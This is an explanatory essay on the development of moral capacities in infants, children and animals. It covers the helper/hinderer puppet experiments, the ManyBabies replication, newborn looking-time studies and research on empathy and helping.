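# How Humans and Other Animals Acquire Moral Capacities

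## What moral capacities are and how their acquisition is studied

Moral competence is the set of capacities for evaluating conduct, caring about others, following norms and governing one's own behaviour accordingly. Newborn humans have very little of it, but children have a good deal by the age of three or four. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that children of about this age protest when one puppet destroys another's property, show guilt over their own misbehaviour, and typically say that hitting would be wrong even if no rule forbade it and an adult had given permission. Some other animals comfort, help or share, though researchers dispute how far the same capacities underlie their behaviour. Psychologists, neuroscientists, biologists and philosophers have tried to explain how humans develop moral competence in their first few years, and how much of that development depends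 on learning.

Through much of the twentieth century, the best-known theories held that morality develops late. Sigmund Freud, who founded psychoanalysis, thought that conscience forms at about five or six, as the child adopts its parents' prohibitions. Behaviourists attributed moral tendencies to conditioning. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget and, after him, the American Lawrence Kohlberg thought that moral development depends mainly on reasoning, and that young children go through a stage of confusing morality with convention. Later findings challenged these views. Preschoolers distinguish morality from convention quite well, toddlers help strangers before they can say much, and in some experiments infants preferred a puppet that had helped another puppet, although other laboratories have had trouble repeating that result. Malle and Robbins, in *Modern Moral Psychology*, describe how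 research on adults shifted its focus from the deliberate reasoning Kohlberg emphasised to quick, emotional intuition and then, over the past decade, partly back towards reasoning. Cushman, Kumar and Railton (2017), in *Moral Learning*, observe that fifteen years of work on the mechanisms of moral judgement had overshadowed the question of how people learn them.

### The parts of moral competence

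Suppose a four-year-old sees a boy shove another child off a swing. She likes the boy less for it. Liking or disliking an individual because of how it treated someone else is called social evaluation. She also feels for the child on the ground and wants him to be all right, which is empathic concern. She would like the swing herself but would not push anyone to get it. This reluctance to hurt others, even when holding back means giving something up, is harm aversion. She also complains that the boy has had three turns and the others none, which shows a sense of fairness. Psychologists study fairness mostly through inequity aversion, the objection to an unequal division. They call it disadvantageous when the objector has less and advantageous when she has more.

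Then she tells the boy that pushing is not allowed. She is applying a norm, a standard of conduct that members of a group treat as binding and criticise or punish people for breaking. If she learns that he tripped, she may let him off. Judging him by his intention takes some theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others. If she later pushes someone herself, with no adult watching, and feels bad about it all afternoon, she has the beginnings of a conscience.

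In the four-year-old these capacities work together, but one can be present without another, so each needs its own evidence. Jensen, Vaish and Schmidt (2014), in *The emergence of human prosociality*, mention sadists, who understand what their victims feel and enjoy it. They also describe newborns who cry when they hear another baby cry, but not when they hear an equally loud noise or a recording of their own crying. This is emotional contagion, coming to feel an emotion because another shows it, and it does not require concern for the other baby. Malle and Robbins warn that the processes behind a person's own moral behaviour differ from those behind her judgements of other people, so a conclusion about the behaviour may not hold for the judgements. Likewise, an infant who prefers a helpful puppet may not be helpful herself.

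Many people also condemn disloyalty, disobedience or impurity, and theorists disagree about whether to call these concerns moral. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality* states that any descriptive definition must distinguish moral codes and judgements from other normative ones, such as those of law and religion. Most definitions include concern for welfare, rights and fairness, and the experiments with small children deal largely with these.

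### Why a toddler hands back a peg

Prosocial behaviour is action that benefits another, whatever its motive. Jensen and colleagues point out that insects and fish behave prosocially by this definition, and that very simple computer programs can appear to. Moral behaviour requires a motive such as concern for the other's welfare or respect for a norm. It need not be kind, since punishing a cheat may be moral even though it hurts the cheat. Much of what children do is merely social, meaning that they do it for the company.

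These are hard to tell apart even in a simple act like handing back a dropped object. In *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees*, Warneken and Tomasello (2006) tested 24 toddlers aged 18 months with an unfamiliar man who ran into trouble in ten different tasks. In one task, twelve of the children saw him drop a clothes peg and fail to reach it, while the other twelve saw him throw it down on purpose. Children handed the peg back far more often when he had dropped it. Six of the ten tasks produced a difference of this kind, and 22 of the 24 children helped at least once. The man gave no reward or praise, and 84 per cent of the helping acts came within ten seconds, before he had looked at the child or said anything.

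The deliberate throw is a good control because it counts against a simple liking for picking things up and suggests that toddlers notice what the man is trying to do. It is much weaker evidence about why they help. Pletti, Scheel and Paulus (2017), in *Intrinsic Altruism or Social Motivation*, set out the rival motives: concern for the adult, a wish to interact with him, "goal contagion" (the child adopts his goal and wants the job finished), and a liking for putting displaced objects back. The control does not rule out a wish to interact, because a man in the middle of a task offers a game to join, while a man who has just thrown his peg away perhaps does not.

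Robert Hepach and colleagues tried to separate the motives by measuring the pupils of two-year-olds, which widen with arousal. An adult dropped a crayon. Some children could then return it, some watched another person return it, and some saw nobody help. Pupils stayed wider in the children who saw nobody help, and it made no difference whether the child or someone else had helped. Hepach's group took this to mean that toddlers want the person to be helped, rather than wanting credit for helping. Pletti and colleagues reply that any unfinished task might keep a child aroused. They also point to an experiment in which twelve objects lay on the floor and the adult needed only half of them. Children with wider pupils moved sooner, whether they picked up a needed object or a useless one, and they kept picking up objects after the needed ones had run out.

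That last result does look more like joining in than helping. But the wish to interact can be used to explain opposite results. Pletti and colleagues use it to explain why arousal falls when a bystander returns the crayon (the chance to join in has passed) and why it stays high in another experiment, where a bystander hands over a towel that the child was about to fetch (the child is frustrated). They have a reason for the difference, since the child in the towel experiment had already failed at one request, but neither result gives much support to a hypothesis that can explain both. They propose what seems to be a better test, which is to give children a chance to interact with the adult without helping and see whether they take it.

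The remaining possible explanation is habit. Warneken and Tomasello thought 18-month-olds too young to have had much verbal encouragement to help, but they may have underestimated how much mothers encourage it. *Helping Infants to Help* (Vreden, Köster and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which over 85 per cent of mothers in a rural Ugandan community, and 35 per cent of English mothers, expected an 18-month-old to help in everyday life. Training through material rewards is less plausible, because in another experiment cited there, 20-month-olds who received such rewards for helping later helped less, while praise had no such effect. In *Happily Unhelpful*, a survey of over 500 parents of children aged one to four, parents attributed the earliest everyday helping to praise and fun, with caring more prominent later, though they were guessing at their children's motives. On present evidence,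 returning the peg is prosocial and shows some understanding of goals, but whether it is moral at 18 months remains open.

### Four ways a capacity can arise

A moral capacity may be present at birth, or it may mature later without teaching, as second teeth do. A child may also learn it from experience, which includes instruction, imitation, reward and noticing what other people do. Or the child may construct it by reasoning, as when two sisters who keep quarrelling over one bicycle work out for themselves that taking turns is fair. The constructivist tradition that began with Piaget defends this last route. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that this view can explain why a new generation sometimes rejects the morality of its elders, since people who reason about what they were taught can reject it. Nativists, who hold that some moral capacities or principles are not learned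 from experience, and theorists of socialisation, who look to parents and culture, have not usually tried to explain this.

The routes can combine. A child might have an unlearned tendency to feel distress when others cry, learn from her father how to respond, and later reason that strangers deserve the same treatment.

An ability that appears early is not necessarily innate, and the clearest cases come from newborns. Chen, Martínez and Cheng (2018), in *The Developmental Origins of the Social Brain*, report that newborns can tell their mother's voice from another woman's, and that a foetus's heart already speeds up at the mother's voice and slows at a stranger's. Genes could not specify how one particular woman sounds, so the child must have learned it in the womb. By contrast, *How to grow a self* cites evidence that foetuses already have a rudimentary preference for face-like patterns.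 They are unlikely to have learned this, since there is almost nothing to see in the womb. Both inferences depend on what the child could have experienced, and age is only a rough guide to that.

A capacity's late appearance is equally weak evidence that it was learned. Lancaster University's *Innate (1)* classes the tendency to attend to where someone is pointing as innate, although it emerges months after the tendency to attend to faces. A capacity may also seem to appear late because the test for it is hard. Children usually fail the traditional tests of whether they understand another person's false belief until about the age of four, but Chen and colleagues cite work in which children under two passed tests that demanded less language. Psychologists still argue over what those easier tests measure. The gap of two years or more between these results is a reason not to date a capacity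 by the first test that children pass.

Part of the difficulty is that "innate" is hard to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009) reviews attempts to define it as genetically specified, as developing in the same way across environments, or as triggered by the environment, and finds problems with each. Khalidi (2015) describes a version of the second definition, canalisation, on which a trait is innate to the degree that its development is insensitive to a range of conditions. But practically every child comes to believe that water is wet, and nobody thinks this belief is innate. Mallon and Weinberg, in *Innateness as Closed Process Invariance*, treat such counterexamples as a general problem for accounts of this type. The same problem arises when interpreting evidence about helping. *The proximate regulation of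 prosocial behaviour* reports that infants in Brazil, Canada, Germany, India and Peru help adults who are struggling with a practical problem, at somewhat varying rates. This could reflect a shared inheritance, or infants could be learning from similar experiences, since adults everywhere drop things and respond with pleasure when they get them back.

Mameli and Bateson (2006) sensibly advise against grouping these notions under one label without strong evidence that the properties go together. *New thinking, innateness and inherited representation* describes the inference from "natural selection produced this trait" to "its development does not depend on learning" as highly unreliable. Selection can favour a creature that learns a certain thing quickly. It is safer to ask the narrower questions of which experiences a child must have had before a capacity appears and what happens without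 them.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Infants cannot answer questions, so experimenters measure where they look and what they reach for. If babies look longer at one event than at another, they can tell the two apart, but they may be looking longer out of surprise, preference or simple interest in movement. Reaching is closer to a choice, but each baby often reaches only once, and small samples can mislead by chance. If sixteen babies with no preference each choose between a helpful puppet and another puppet, twelve or more will choose the helper about 4 per cent of the time. Recordings of brain activity can show precisely when a response occurs, but what the response means remains similarly uncertain.

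Longitudinal studies follow the same children over time and can overturn conclusions drawn from observations at a single point. In 2014, Jensen and colleagues stated as fact that newborns imitate facial expressions. In 2018, Chen and colleagues reported a longitudinal study that found no such imitation and attributed the earlier results to one-off comparisons.

Following children over time does not by itself reveal causes. Vreden and colleagues filmed 273 mothers in rural Uganda, urban Uganda and the United Kingdom as they asked their 16-month-olds to put three objects in a box, and rated how insistent each mother was. They also tested whether the infants would hand dropped cups and bottles back to an experimenter, at 16 months and again at 22 months, when 221 infants returned. Infants with more insistent mothers handed back more objects at both ages. Insistence may teach helping, but mothers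 may also insist more with a child who tends to comply, or some inherited trait may make mothers firm and infants busy and obliging. Comparisons between whole societies can even show the opposite pattern. British mothers were the least insistent of the three groups, yet their infants put the most objects in the box.

Twin studies address the inherited part. Identical twins share practically all their genetic variants and fraternal twins about half of those that vary, so if identical twins resemble each other more, genes are a likely reason. A simple estimate of heritability, the share of the variation between people that goes with genetic differences, is

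$$h^2 = 2(r_{MZ} - r_{DZ})$$

where $r_{MZ}$ is the correlation between identical twins on some measure and $r_{DZ}$ the correlation between fraternal twins. If the correlations for, say, comforting were 0.6 and 0.4, heritability would be 0.4. The estimate assumes that parents and others do not treat identical twins more alike in ways that matter to the trait. Even a perfect estimate would leave the question of nativism open, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy insists, heritability and innateness are different things. Having five fingers is about as unlearned as a trait can be. Its heritability is nevertheless low, since most of the people with fewer lost them in accidents. Conversely, a capacity that every child has to learn may be highly heritable if some children inherit a greater readiness to learn it.

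Cross-fostering separates descent from upbringing more directly. Experimenters give young animals to foster parents from another family, strain or species and see whom the young come to resemble. The method cannot remove the effects of what happened in the womb. The nearest human equivalent is adoption, but agencies choose the homes rather than assigning them at random. A milder manipulation is to change an animal's companions. Chen and colleagues describe rats that would not free a trapped stranger of a different strain, but would free a rat of that strain if the two had lived together. Experience evidently affects whom a rat helps, but this design cannot show whether it also creates the tendency to help.

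Deprivation studies examine the effects of missing an ordinary experience. *Better Language — Faster Helper* compares toddlers raised in families with those raised in institutions. An experimenter stirring tea drops her spoon through a narrow hole into a box that is open on the child's side, and observers record whether the child returns it and how quickly. A difference between the groups would suggest that something about family life matters, but would not identify what. Children in institutions may lack steady affection, conversation, good food and stimulation all at once, and some had troubles before they arrived. Experiments on animals can remove one thing at a time, but applying their results to children requires a long inference.

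Studies of brain injury can help identify which parts of the brain a moral capacity depends on, and the age at injury matters a great deal. Suppose that adults who suffer damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes that helps attach emotional value to choices, can still state moral rules but are worse at acting on them, while people who suffered the same damage in infancy never properly grasped the rules. The region would then matter for acquiring moral knowledge as well as for using it. Such patients are rare, and their injuries are seldom confined to one region. An infant's brain may also reorganise after damage, and an injured child often grows up in a family under strain, so even in a clear case it is hard to separate the effects of the injury from those of an unusual childhood.

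## Infants' preference for those who help

Social evaluation is among the moral capacities that psychologists claim to find earliest. Much of the debate about it goes back to a puppet show described in *Social Evaluation by Preverbal Infants* (2007), in which Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom reported that babies of six and ten months prefer a character that helps another up a hill to one that pushes it back down. The result became a main support for the view that part of human morality is innate. A replication in 37 laboratories has since found no such preference, but a study of newborns has found something resembling it in five-day-olds.

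### The hill experiment

Hamlin described the show in full in a later paper, *An Eye on Animacy and Intention* (2015). The climber, usually a red wooden disc with large googly eyes, starts at the bottom of a hill that has a gentle slope and then a steep one. It climbs the gentle slope easily. On the steep one it gets a third of the way up and comes back down, then tries again and comes back down from two thirds of the way. In some showings, a helper, say a blue square, comes up from below on the third attempt and bumps the climber to the top, where the climber bounces up and down for several seconds. In others, a hinderer, say a yellow triangle, comes down from above on the third attempt and bumps the climber back, and it rolls end over end to the bottom. The two shapes swapped roles for other babies, so a liking for blue or for squares could not produce the result.

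The babies watched the two versions in turn until their attention fell to a preset level. An experimenter then offered them the helper and the hinderer and noted which one each baby reached for. All 12 six-month-olds and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds chose the helper.

To test whether babies simply like things that go up, Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom showed other babies a plain red block with no eyes that never moved by itself. One character pushed it smoothly up the hill and another pushed it smoothly down. Babies of both ages chose the two characters about equally often, which suggests that the climber's apparent wish to reach the top had mattered to the babies in the first groups.

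The three psychologists, quoted in Goldman's *Origins of Morality Puppet Show Style*, say the babies' choice might bear on morality because it resembled the judgement of an unbiased third party. The babies had never dealt with any of the characters and had nothing to gain from the climber's success.

Hamlin's group then varied the story. *Moral Judgment and Action in Preverbal Infants and Toddlers* (Hamlin, 2013) describes one show in which a puppet struggled to open a box with a toy inside, while a second puppet helped lift the lid and a third slammed it shut. In another, a puppet dropped a ball, which one puppet gave back and another stole. In every study of babies old enough to reach, between 75 and 100 per cent chose the helper, but babies had no preference when the puppets did the same things to a mechanical claw. Three-month-olds cannot yet reach, so the experimenters measured their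 attention instead. Babies that age showed an aversion to the hinderer, but a liking for the helper appeared only by six months.

### Bouncing and googly eyes

In 2012 Damian Scarf and colleagues noticed that the climber bounced only after the helper had pushed it up. Babies might enjoy the bouncing and reach for whichever character they associate with it. The control with the eyeless block could not rule this out, because the block never bounced. Scarf's group made its own version of the show and varied when the climber bounced. When it bounced at the top after being helped, ten-month-olds preferred the helper. When it bounced at the bottom after being hindered, they preferred the hinderer. When it bounced both times, they had no preference.

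Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom replied that Scarf's show had obscured what the climber was trying to do. In the original, the climber's pupils always pointed uphill, but the pupils of Scarf's climber were loose, so on a slope it looked down much of the time. The original climber slowed as it went up and sped up as it came down, as if struggling and then falling. Scarf's moved fast in both directions, kept rising between the helper's bumps, and started down before the hinderer touched it. Babies who could not tell that the climber wanted to reach the top would have no reason to see anyone as helpful, and might choose based on the bouncing instead. This reply is reasonable, but Hamlin later acknowledged that the original paper did not mention the fixed eyes in its description of the methods, although they were visible in the online videos.

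To separate the two explanations, Hamlin showed each of four sets of videos to a different group of babies aged 6 to 11 months.

| Video | Climber's eyes | Bounce at the top | Babies choosing the helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original from 2007 | Fixed uphill | Yes | 20 of 24 |
| Scarf's | Loose | Yes | 9 of 24 |
| New | Fixed uphill | No | 19 of 25 |
| New | Not fixed uphill | Yes | 12 of 25 |

The babies who saw no bounce still preferred the helper, so bouncing cannot fully explain the preference. The results from Scarf's own video are harder to interpret. When the climber bounced at the top, the babies in Scarf's study preferred the helper, but those in Hamlin's study did not, even though they watched videos that Scarf's group had published. The difference may be due to the wider range of ages Hamlin tested, or results from groups of about this size may be unstable.

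Babies may also simply like to see an object move in the direction its eyes face. The helper moves the climber in that direction, and the hinderer moves it the other way. This preference would produce all four results in the table and would leave babies indifferent to a block without eyes. It would not explain why they prefer the puppet that returns a ball, so it accounts for the hill experiments but not the whole series.

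### How strong the preference could be

In a 2018 meta-analysis of the available studies, Francesco Margoni and Luca Surian found that 68 per cent of infants chose the prosocial character. The estimate fell to 64 per cent when they corrected for the fact that studies that find no effect are less likely to be published. According to the research blog Babies Learning Language (2024), the pooled evidence showed an effect that varied between laboratories but that researchers had found quite often.

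If 64 per cent is about right, the original result was extraordinary. The probability that all 12 babies in a group choose the helper is then

$$0.64^{12} \approx 0.005,$$

or about once in 200 such experiments. The typical result would be seven or eight out of 12.

Small samples can also make the preference look stronger than it is. By the usual standard, a laboratory testing 12 babies can be reasonably sure they are not choosing at random only if at least ten pick the same character. If the true rate of choosing the helper is 64 per cent, ten or more will pick the helper only about 14 per cent of the time. So if many laboratories each tested 12 babies, roughly six in seven would find nothing convincing, and the rest would report a preference of at least 83 per cent. A reader who saw only those reports would greatly overestimate the preference. A laboratory would need about 100 babies to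 have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true rate of 64 per cent.

Luck does not easily explain the run of strong results from Hamlin's laboratory, however. If 64 per cent of babies truly preferred the helper, a study of 16 babies would find a preference of 75 per cent or more about a quarter of the time, so a long unbroken run of such results would be very unlikely. Babies in that laboratory may have had a stronger preference because of something about how its staff performed the shows, or weaker results may have gone unpublished. The percentages alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

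### The replication in 37 laboratories

ManyBabies, a network of infancy researchers who run the same experiment in many laboratories at once, repeated the hill experiment in its fourth project. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (Lucca, Yuen and colleagues, 2025) reports that 37 laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 babies and included 567 of them, aged 5.5 to 10.5 months, in the analysis. The researchers registered their plan in advance, so they could not choose the analysis to suit the result. Hamlin helped to run the project and is the paper's last named author, so it is hard to dismiss the study as the work of people who did not know the method or wanted it to fail.

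Babies saw either a social version, with a climber, or a non-social version, in which the characters pushed an inanimate object up or down. In the social version, 49.34 per cent chose the helper. In the non-social version, 55.85 per cent chose the character that pushed the object up. Neither figure differed reliably from 50 per cent, and the two did not differ reliably from each other. If babies were evaluating social behaviour, they should have chosen the upward pusher more often when it helped a climber, but they chose it slightly less often.

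The two percentages and the total imply that at least 300 babies saw the social version, so the margin of error on the 49.34 per cent figure is five or six percentage points. If the true preference under these conditions were 64 per cent, a result this low would occur less than once in a million attempts. A preference of 54 per cent remains possible, but no experiment of the usual size could detect it.

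Lucca and colleagues conclude that infants' preference for the helper in the hill show is weaker than earlier estimates, develops later, or does not exist. This conclusion applies only to the hill show, since they did not test the box or the ball. A baby who prefers neither character may still understand what each of them did.

One possible defence of the original finding is that testing in dozens of places adds noise. Some babies will have been tired or distracted, and a baby who is not following the story chooses at random, which pulls the average towards half. Babies Learning Language notes that the third ManyBabies project also found no effect, so either several well-known findings about infants are fragile or the many-lab format makes effects hard to detect. But for noise alone to bring 64 per cent down to 55, about the highest figure compatible with the result, nearly two thirds of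 the included babies would have had to choose at random.

Another defence is that the show itself was different. PsyPost's *Are Babies Moral Blank Slates* points out that ManyBabies used a video with digital characters instead of the original live puppets, and that an earlier failure to replicate seemed to come from googly eyes pointing the wrong way. The article says that the new result "perhaps" shows that babies are blank slates. Video alone is unlikely to be the problem, because Hamlin's 2015 experiment also used a television screen and 20 of 24 babies chose the helper. That experiment showed recordings of real objects, though, and animated figures might matter less to a baby. Another team had already received detailed advice from Hamlin on procedure, and only 16 of 32 infants chose the helper, which counts against this explanation.

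### Five-day-old babies

*Human Newborns Spontaneously Attend to Prosocial Interactions* (Geraci, Surian and colleagues, 2025) reports this preference in babies about five days old at a hospital in Catania, Italy, even though older babies may have trouble showing it in animations. Hamlin also co-authored this study. Newborns cannot reach for anything, so the researchers played two looping animations side by side for a minute, swapped their sides for another minute, and timed how long each baby looked at each one. The characters were grey balls without faces.

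In the first experiment, one animation showed a ball approaching another ball, and a second showed it backing away. Eighteen newborns looked at the approach for 44.5 seconds on average and at the avoidance for 25.1. Another 18 saw control animations in which the ball being approached or avoided never moved by itself, and they looked at both for almost the same time, 30.6 and 30.8 seconds.

The second experiment used a simplified hill scene. In one animation, a ball twice started up a slope and fell back, and then another ball pushed it to the top. In the other animation, the second ball pushed it to the bottom. The 18 newborns who saw these animations looked at the helping for 45.6 seconds and at the hindering for 30.1 seconds. In the control, the ball on the slope made no attempt to climb. Another 18 newborns saw this version and looked at the upward push for 31.6 seconds and the downward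 push for 37.5 seconds, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance.

Geraci and colleagues preregistered a third experiment that repeated the second. The 18 newborns again looked longer at the helping, 45.2 seconds versus 28.2. The first author was moving to another university and losing access to newborns, so the team ran the social version first and never got to run the non-social control.

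In each of the three experiments, 14 of the 18 newborns in the social condition looked longer at the friendlier animation. The total, 42 out of 54, is very unlikely to be chance, and the person timing the looks did not know which animation was on which side, so these newborns probably did look longer at the helping and approaching balls. The reason is much less certain, partly because of the missing control. During the first minute of the second experiment, newborns in the control condition looked longer at the downward push, 22.8 seconds against 12.9, although the difference disappeared in the second minute. Newborns apparently notice differences in movement alone. The third experiment confirms that they look longer at the helping animation, but the evidence that this depends on the climber's own efforts comes from a single group of 18.

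Even a complete control would leave a problem, because removing the climber's efforts removes its movement as well as its apparent goal. The climber moves up in both animations, and the other ball moves it further up when helping and pushes it down when hindering. A newborn who likes two things to move the same way would look longer at the helping, but would have no basis for a preference when one ball is inert. Geraci and colleagues acknowledge that the newborns may have responded to "social alignment", meaning that one agent acts with or like another, and that this may be hard to separate from a preference for helping in animations simple enough for newborns. They add that all the babies were White and Italian, so researchers would need to test others before generalising.

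### The argument for an innate moral core

Hamlin uses the phrase "moral core" for aspects of morality that develop without particular moral experiences, such as being helped or harmed, watching others being helped or harmed, or being taught right from wrong. She thinks it evolved because people who cooperate need to identify those who do not. The part of her case that concerns social evaluation can be put like this:

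1. Infants can tell helping from hindering.
2. They respond to the social meaning of the acts, that is, to one character's furthering or blocking another's goal, rather than to movement or appearance.
3. Their response is an evaluation. They like the helper, dislike the hinderer, or both.
4. They have had no chance to learn to respond in this way.
5. Therefore part of morality is unlearned.

The safest premise is that infants can tell helping from hindering. Hamlin cites experiments in which infants treated helping as positive and hindering as negative and, by the end of their first year, understood that being helped or hindered affects whom a character prefers. The ManyBabies result does not count against these findings, since infants can distinguish the two acts without preferring the helper. The newborns' looking times suggest that infants can distinguish such scenes almost from birth,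 even if only by how the balls move.

Some of the best evidence that infants respond to the social meaning of an action comes from an experiment in which the helper and the hinderer make the same movement. Ten-month-olds watched a puppet repeatedly pick one of two toys. Later, when it could reach neither, one puppet lifted a door to give it access to the toy it had picked, and another lifted a door to the toy it had avoided. The babies strongly preferred the first door-lifter, but only if both door-lifters had seen which toy the puppet picked. Theories about bouncing or upward movement don't explain this result. However, it comes from the laboratory whose hill experiment failed to replicate, and an independent team should repeat it before anyone relies on it heavily. ManyBabies directly tested whether social meaning matters to infants by comparing a climber with an object, and found no sign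 that the climber made a difference.

Reaching is closer to a choice than looking is, so the newborns' longer looks support this premise only weakly. The babies in 37 laboratories reached for the two characters equally often, which is important evidence against it.

Even if infants do prefer helpers in some settings, they may be choosing company rather than judging conduct. Hamlin reports that infants also prefer a puppet that hinders a hinderer to one that helps the hinderer, which could be an early sense that wrongdoers deserve punishment. But they also prefer puppets that hinder a character who has done nothing wrong and is merely unlike themselves. Hamlin suggests that infants may like the enemies of their enemies. This kind of evaluation would be useful for picking allies, but it fits poorly with the impartial judgment that the 2007 paper described, because an impartial judge would not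 care whether the victim resembled her.

**Having no chance to learn.** A six-month-old has been fed, lifted and handed things, and has watched adults do the same for each other, so it would be surprising if she had learned nothing about help. Geraci and colleagues accept that this is a weakness of the earlier studies, in which even the youngest babies had about three months of experience. Their own experiments are much stronger on this point because they tested five-day-olds, who have had hardly any time to see one ball push another. People do approach a newborn and move away from her, but an approach can lead to a cuddle or to a needle in the heel, so she has little reason to associate it with good things. Geraci and colleagues also mention experiments suggesting that female chicks with no relevant visual experience avoid an aggressive agent relative to its victim. In an interview with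 UBC Psychology (*Kindness Counts*), Hamlin said that learning was a very unlikely explanation for the newborns' preference, but that the study "doesn't settle that debate".

No single age group supports all of the premises. Newborns have had almost no chance to learn, but it is unclear whether they respond to social meaning or evaluate anything. Ten-month-olds may do both, but they have had ten months to learn. Combining the two findings requires assuming that newborns look at a helping ball for the same reason that older babies reach for a helpful puppet. ManyBabies found no preference at the ages in between, which makes this assumption harder to accept. Nativists could say that the older babies' preference develops later than Hamlin thought, which is one of the possibilities that Lucca and colleagues leave open, but a later onset also gives babies more time to learn it. They could also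 say that looking and reaching depend on different abilities. That may well be true, but it would make the newborns' looking weaker evidence about the older babies' liking.

Defenders of innate morality can cite other findings, such as that newborns cry when other babies cry, or that infants seem to expect people to divide things equally. But each finding needs its own evidence that the response is moral and unlearned, and none would fix the problems with the argument from infants' preference for helpers over hinderers.

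Even if every premise were true, whether part of morality is unlearned would depend on what counts as part of morality. A liking for helpful individuals is probably necessary for some moral judgements, and in that sense one could call it part of morality. But a chick that avoids an aggressor presumably does not think the aggressor has broken a rule, and nothing in these experiments indicates that a baby thinks the hinderer *ought* to have behaved differently. Hamlin's appeal to evolution does not establish that part of morality is unlearned, since selection can also favour quick learners.

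She also holds that the core stays essentially intact throughout life and constrains what people learn later. To test that, psychologists would have to follow children from infancy and see whether those who preferred helpers more strongly as babies judge or behave differently at, say, four years old. The hill and newborn experiments recorded each baby's response only once. At present it is reasonable to think that humans are born with a tendency to look at some kinds of interaction more than others, which could help them learn who is helpful. Calling this tendency a moral core assumes a connection with later moral judgement that these experiments were not designed to show.

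## Empathy, concern and helping in children and other animals

A baby who reaches for a helpful puppet may not care what happens to the climber it helped. To find out whether children care about others, psychologists watch what they do when someone nearby is hurt or needs help. Researchers have put apes and rats in similar situations. In every species, this behavior is hard to interpret because an animal can comfort or help another for self-interested reasons.

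### Four responses to distress

Suppose a boy at a nursery traps his finger in a drawer and howls. Ana, a baby in the next room, hears him and starts howling too, a reaction called emotional contagion. She doesn't know what happened and might well cry at a recording of crying. Ben feels anxious and wants the noise to stop, so he buries his face in a carer's lap. Psychologists call this personal distress, or self-distress. Clara shows empathic concern. She looks worried, watches the boy and pats his arm. Dan remembers that the boy likes a particular blanket and fetches it. This is perspective-taking, which means working out what another person feels or needs from their situation.

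Ben and Clara are both upset, but only Clara is concerned for someone else. Davidov, Paz and colleagues (2020), in *Caring babies*, attribute the difference to how well the child regulates the arousal, since a child who is too agitated ends up worrying about herself. One way to tell the two apart is to make it easy to leave, in which case Ben should go and Clara should stay. Facial expressions also help distinguish them. Ruffman, Then and colleagues (2019), in *Lifespan differences in emotional contagion while watching emotion-eliciting videos*, note that a sad or sympathetic expression goes fairly consistently with helping, while tension and pressed lips do not. Help that fits the other's need is a sign of perspective-taking, but it does not prove concern, because Dan may help only to get some quiet.

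### Hoffman's sequence

The American psychologist Martin Hoffman gave the best-known account of how children get from Ana's response to Dan's. He described roughly five steps:

1. Newborns cry when they hear another newborn cry.
2. Towards the end of the first year, a baby who sees another child fall still responds as if she had been hurt herself, perhaps by sucking her thumb and crawling to her mother.
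3. Early in the second year, she knows that the other child is the one who is hurt and tries to help, but she offers what would comfort her, such as her own teddy.
4. From about two or three, she begins to understand that other people have thoughts and feelings different from hers, and her help fits better.
5. In later childhood, she understands that people have lives beyond the present moment. She can feel for a girl who is poor or chronically ill, even if the girl is laughing just now.

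On this account, distress moves children from birth, and their growing understanding of other people turns the feeling into concern. Children should therefore not show concern until they can tell their own feelings from someone else's. Jensen and colleagues report that children recognise themselves in a mirror from about 18 months, roughly when they start to help others appropriately. *The development of sympathy from 5 to 7 years* points out that Hoffman offered no data of his own, but cites twin studies in which concern and prosocial behaviour increased between 14 and 36 months.

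The link with self-recognition is less certain than the timing suggests. Ruffman and colleagues report that toddlers' concern was related to self-recognition when mothers assessed self-recognition by questionnaire, but not when the toddlers took a recognition test. Infants also seem better at telling their own distress from others' than the early steps imply. They respond differently to recordings of their own crying than to other infants' crying, and *Prosocial and Aggressive Behavior* adds that they can tell videos of themselves from videos of other infants.

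Concern may also appear earlier than Hoffman's theory allows. Roth-Hanania, Davidov and Zahn-Waxler (2011), in *Empathy development from 8 to 16 months*, observed 37 infants while their mothers pretended to be hurt and while a video showed another child in distress. The infants showed modest concern before their first birthday, and it increased gradually after that, but they rarely did anything to help until the second year. *Caring babies*, a later study by Davidov's group, followed 165 Israeli infants from the age of three months. Infants who showed more concern early on later did more to help people in distress. The study concludes that concern develops much earlier and more gradually than the stage theories assumed. In *Concern for others in the first year of life* (2013), members of the same group had already argued that an infant can feel for someone else without being able to reflect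 on herself.

How much this damages Hoffman's account depends on what counts as concern in a baby who can't yet crawl. The evidence is mostly facial expressions, such as a sobered look or a furrowed brow. Ruffman and colleagues object that on one common four-point scale, a score of two requires only a fleeting change of expression, and two-year-olds averaged 2.45. A furrowed brow can also mean confusion. In an experiment on older adults, those who furrowed their brows more at angry faces were worse at recognising the anger. The link with later helping makes confusion a less likely explanation, since there is no obvious reason why confused babies would go on to help more. But an interest in people could also explain the link, since it might lead a baby to watch them closely at six months and join in with them at 18 months.

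*The typical and atypical development of empathy* reports that children under three, observed in their own classrooms, mostly ignored a crying classmate. Even in experiments, according to Ruffman and colleagues, only about a quarter of toddlers show concern and about half do something prosocial.

### Crying, white noise and a stolen necklace

For decades psychologists took newborns' crying at other newborns' cries, the first step in Hoffman's sequence, as emotional contagion. But newborns cry much less at the cries of an older infant, who is presumably just as distressed. Ruffman and colleagues suggest that newborns may simply find a newborn's cry, which is lower in pitch, more unpleasant. Sounds can be very unpleasant without expressing emotion. In one survey, adults rated the unpleasantness of a knife scraping a bottle at 8.1 out of 9 and that of a baby's cry at 5.9.

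Ruffman's group then tested whether older children respond to the distress in a cry or to the noise. They showed 52 two-year-olds and 61 adults four one-minute videos of different infants. One infant cried, one laughed, one babbled, and one had a neutral face while white noise rose and fell like crying. The mothers wore blindfolds and headphones so they could not influence the children on their laps. Coders rated each viewer's happiness and sadness on five-point scales. Adults looked less happy during the crying than during the white noise, but toddlers looked the same during both. Toddlers did look happier when the infant laughed. Ruffman and colleagues conclude that toddlers were reacting to an unpleasant sound, and that earlier studies had found empathy partly because they lacked a white-noise control.

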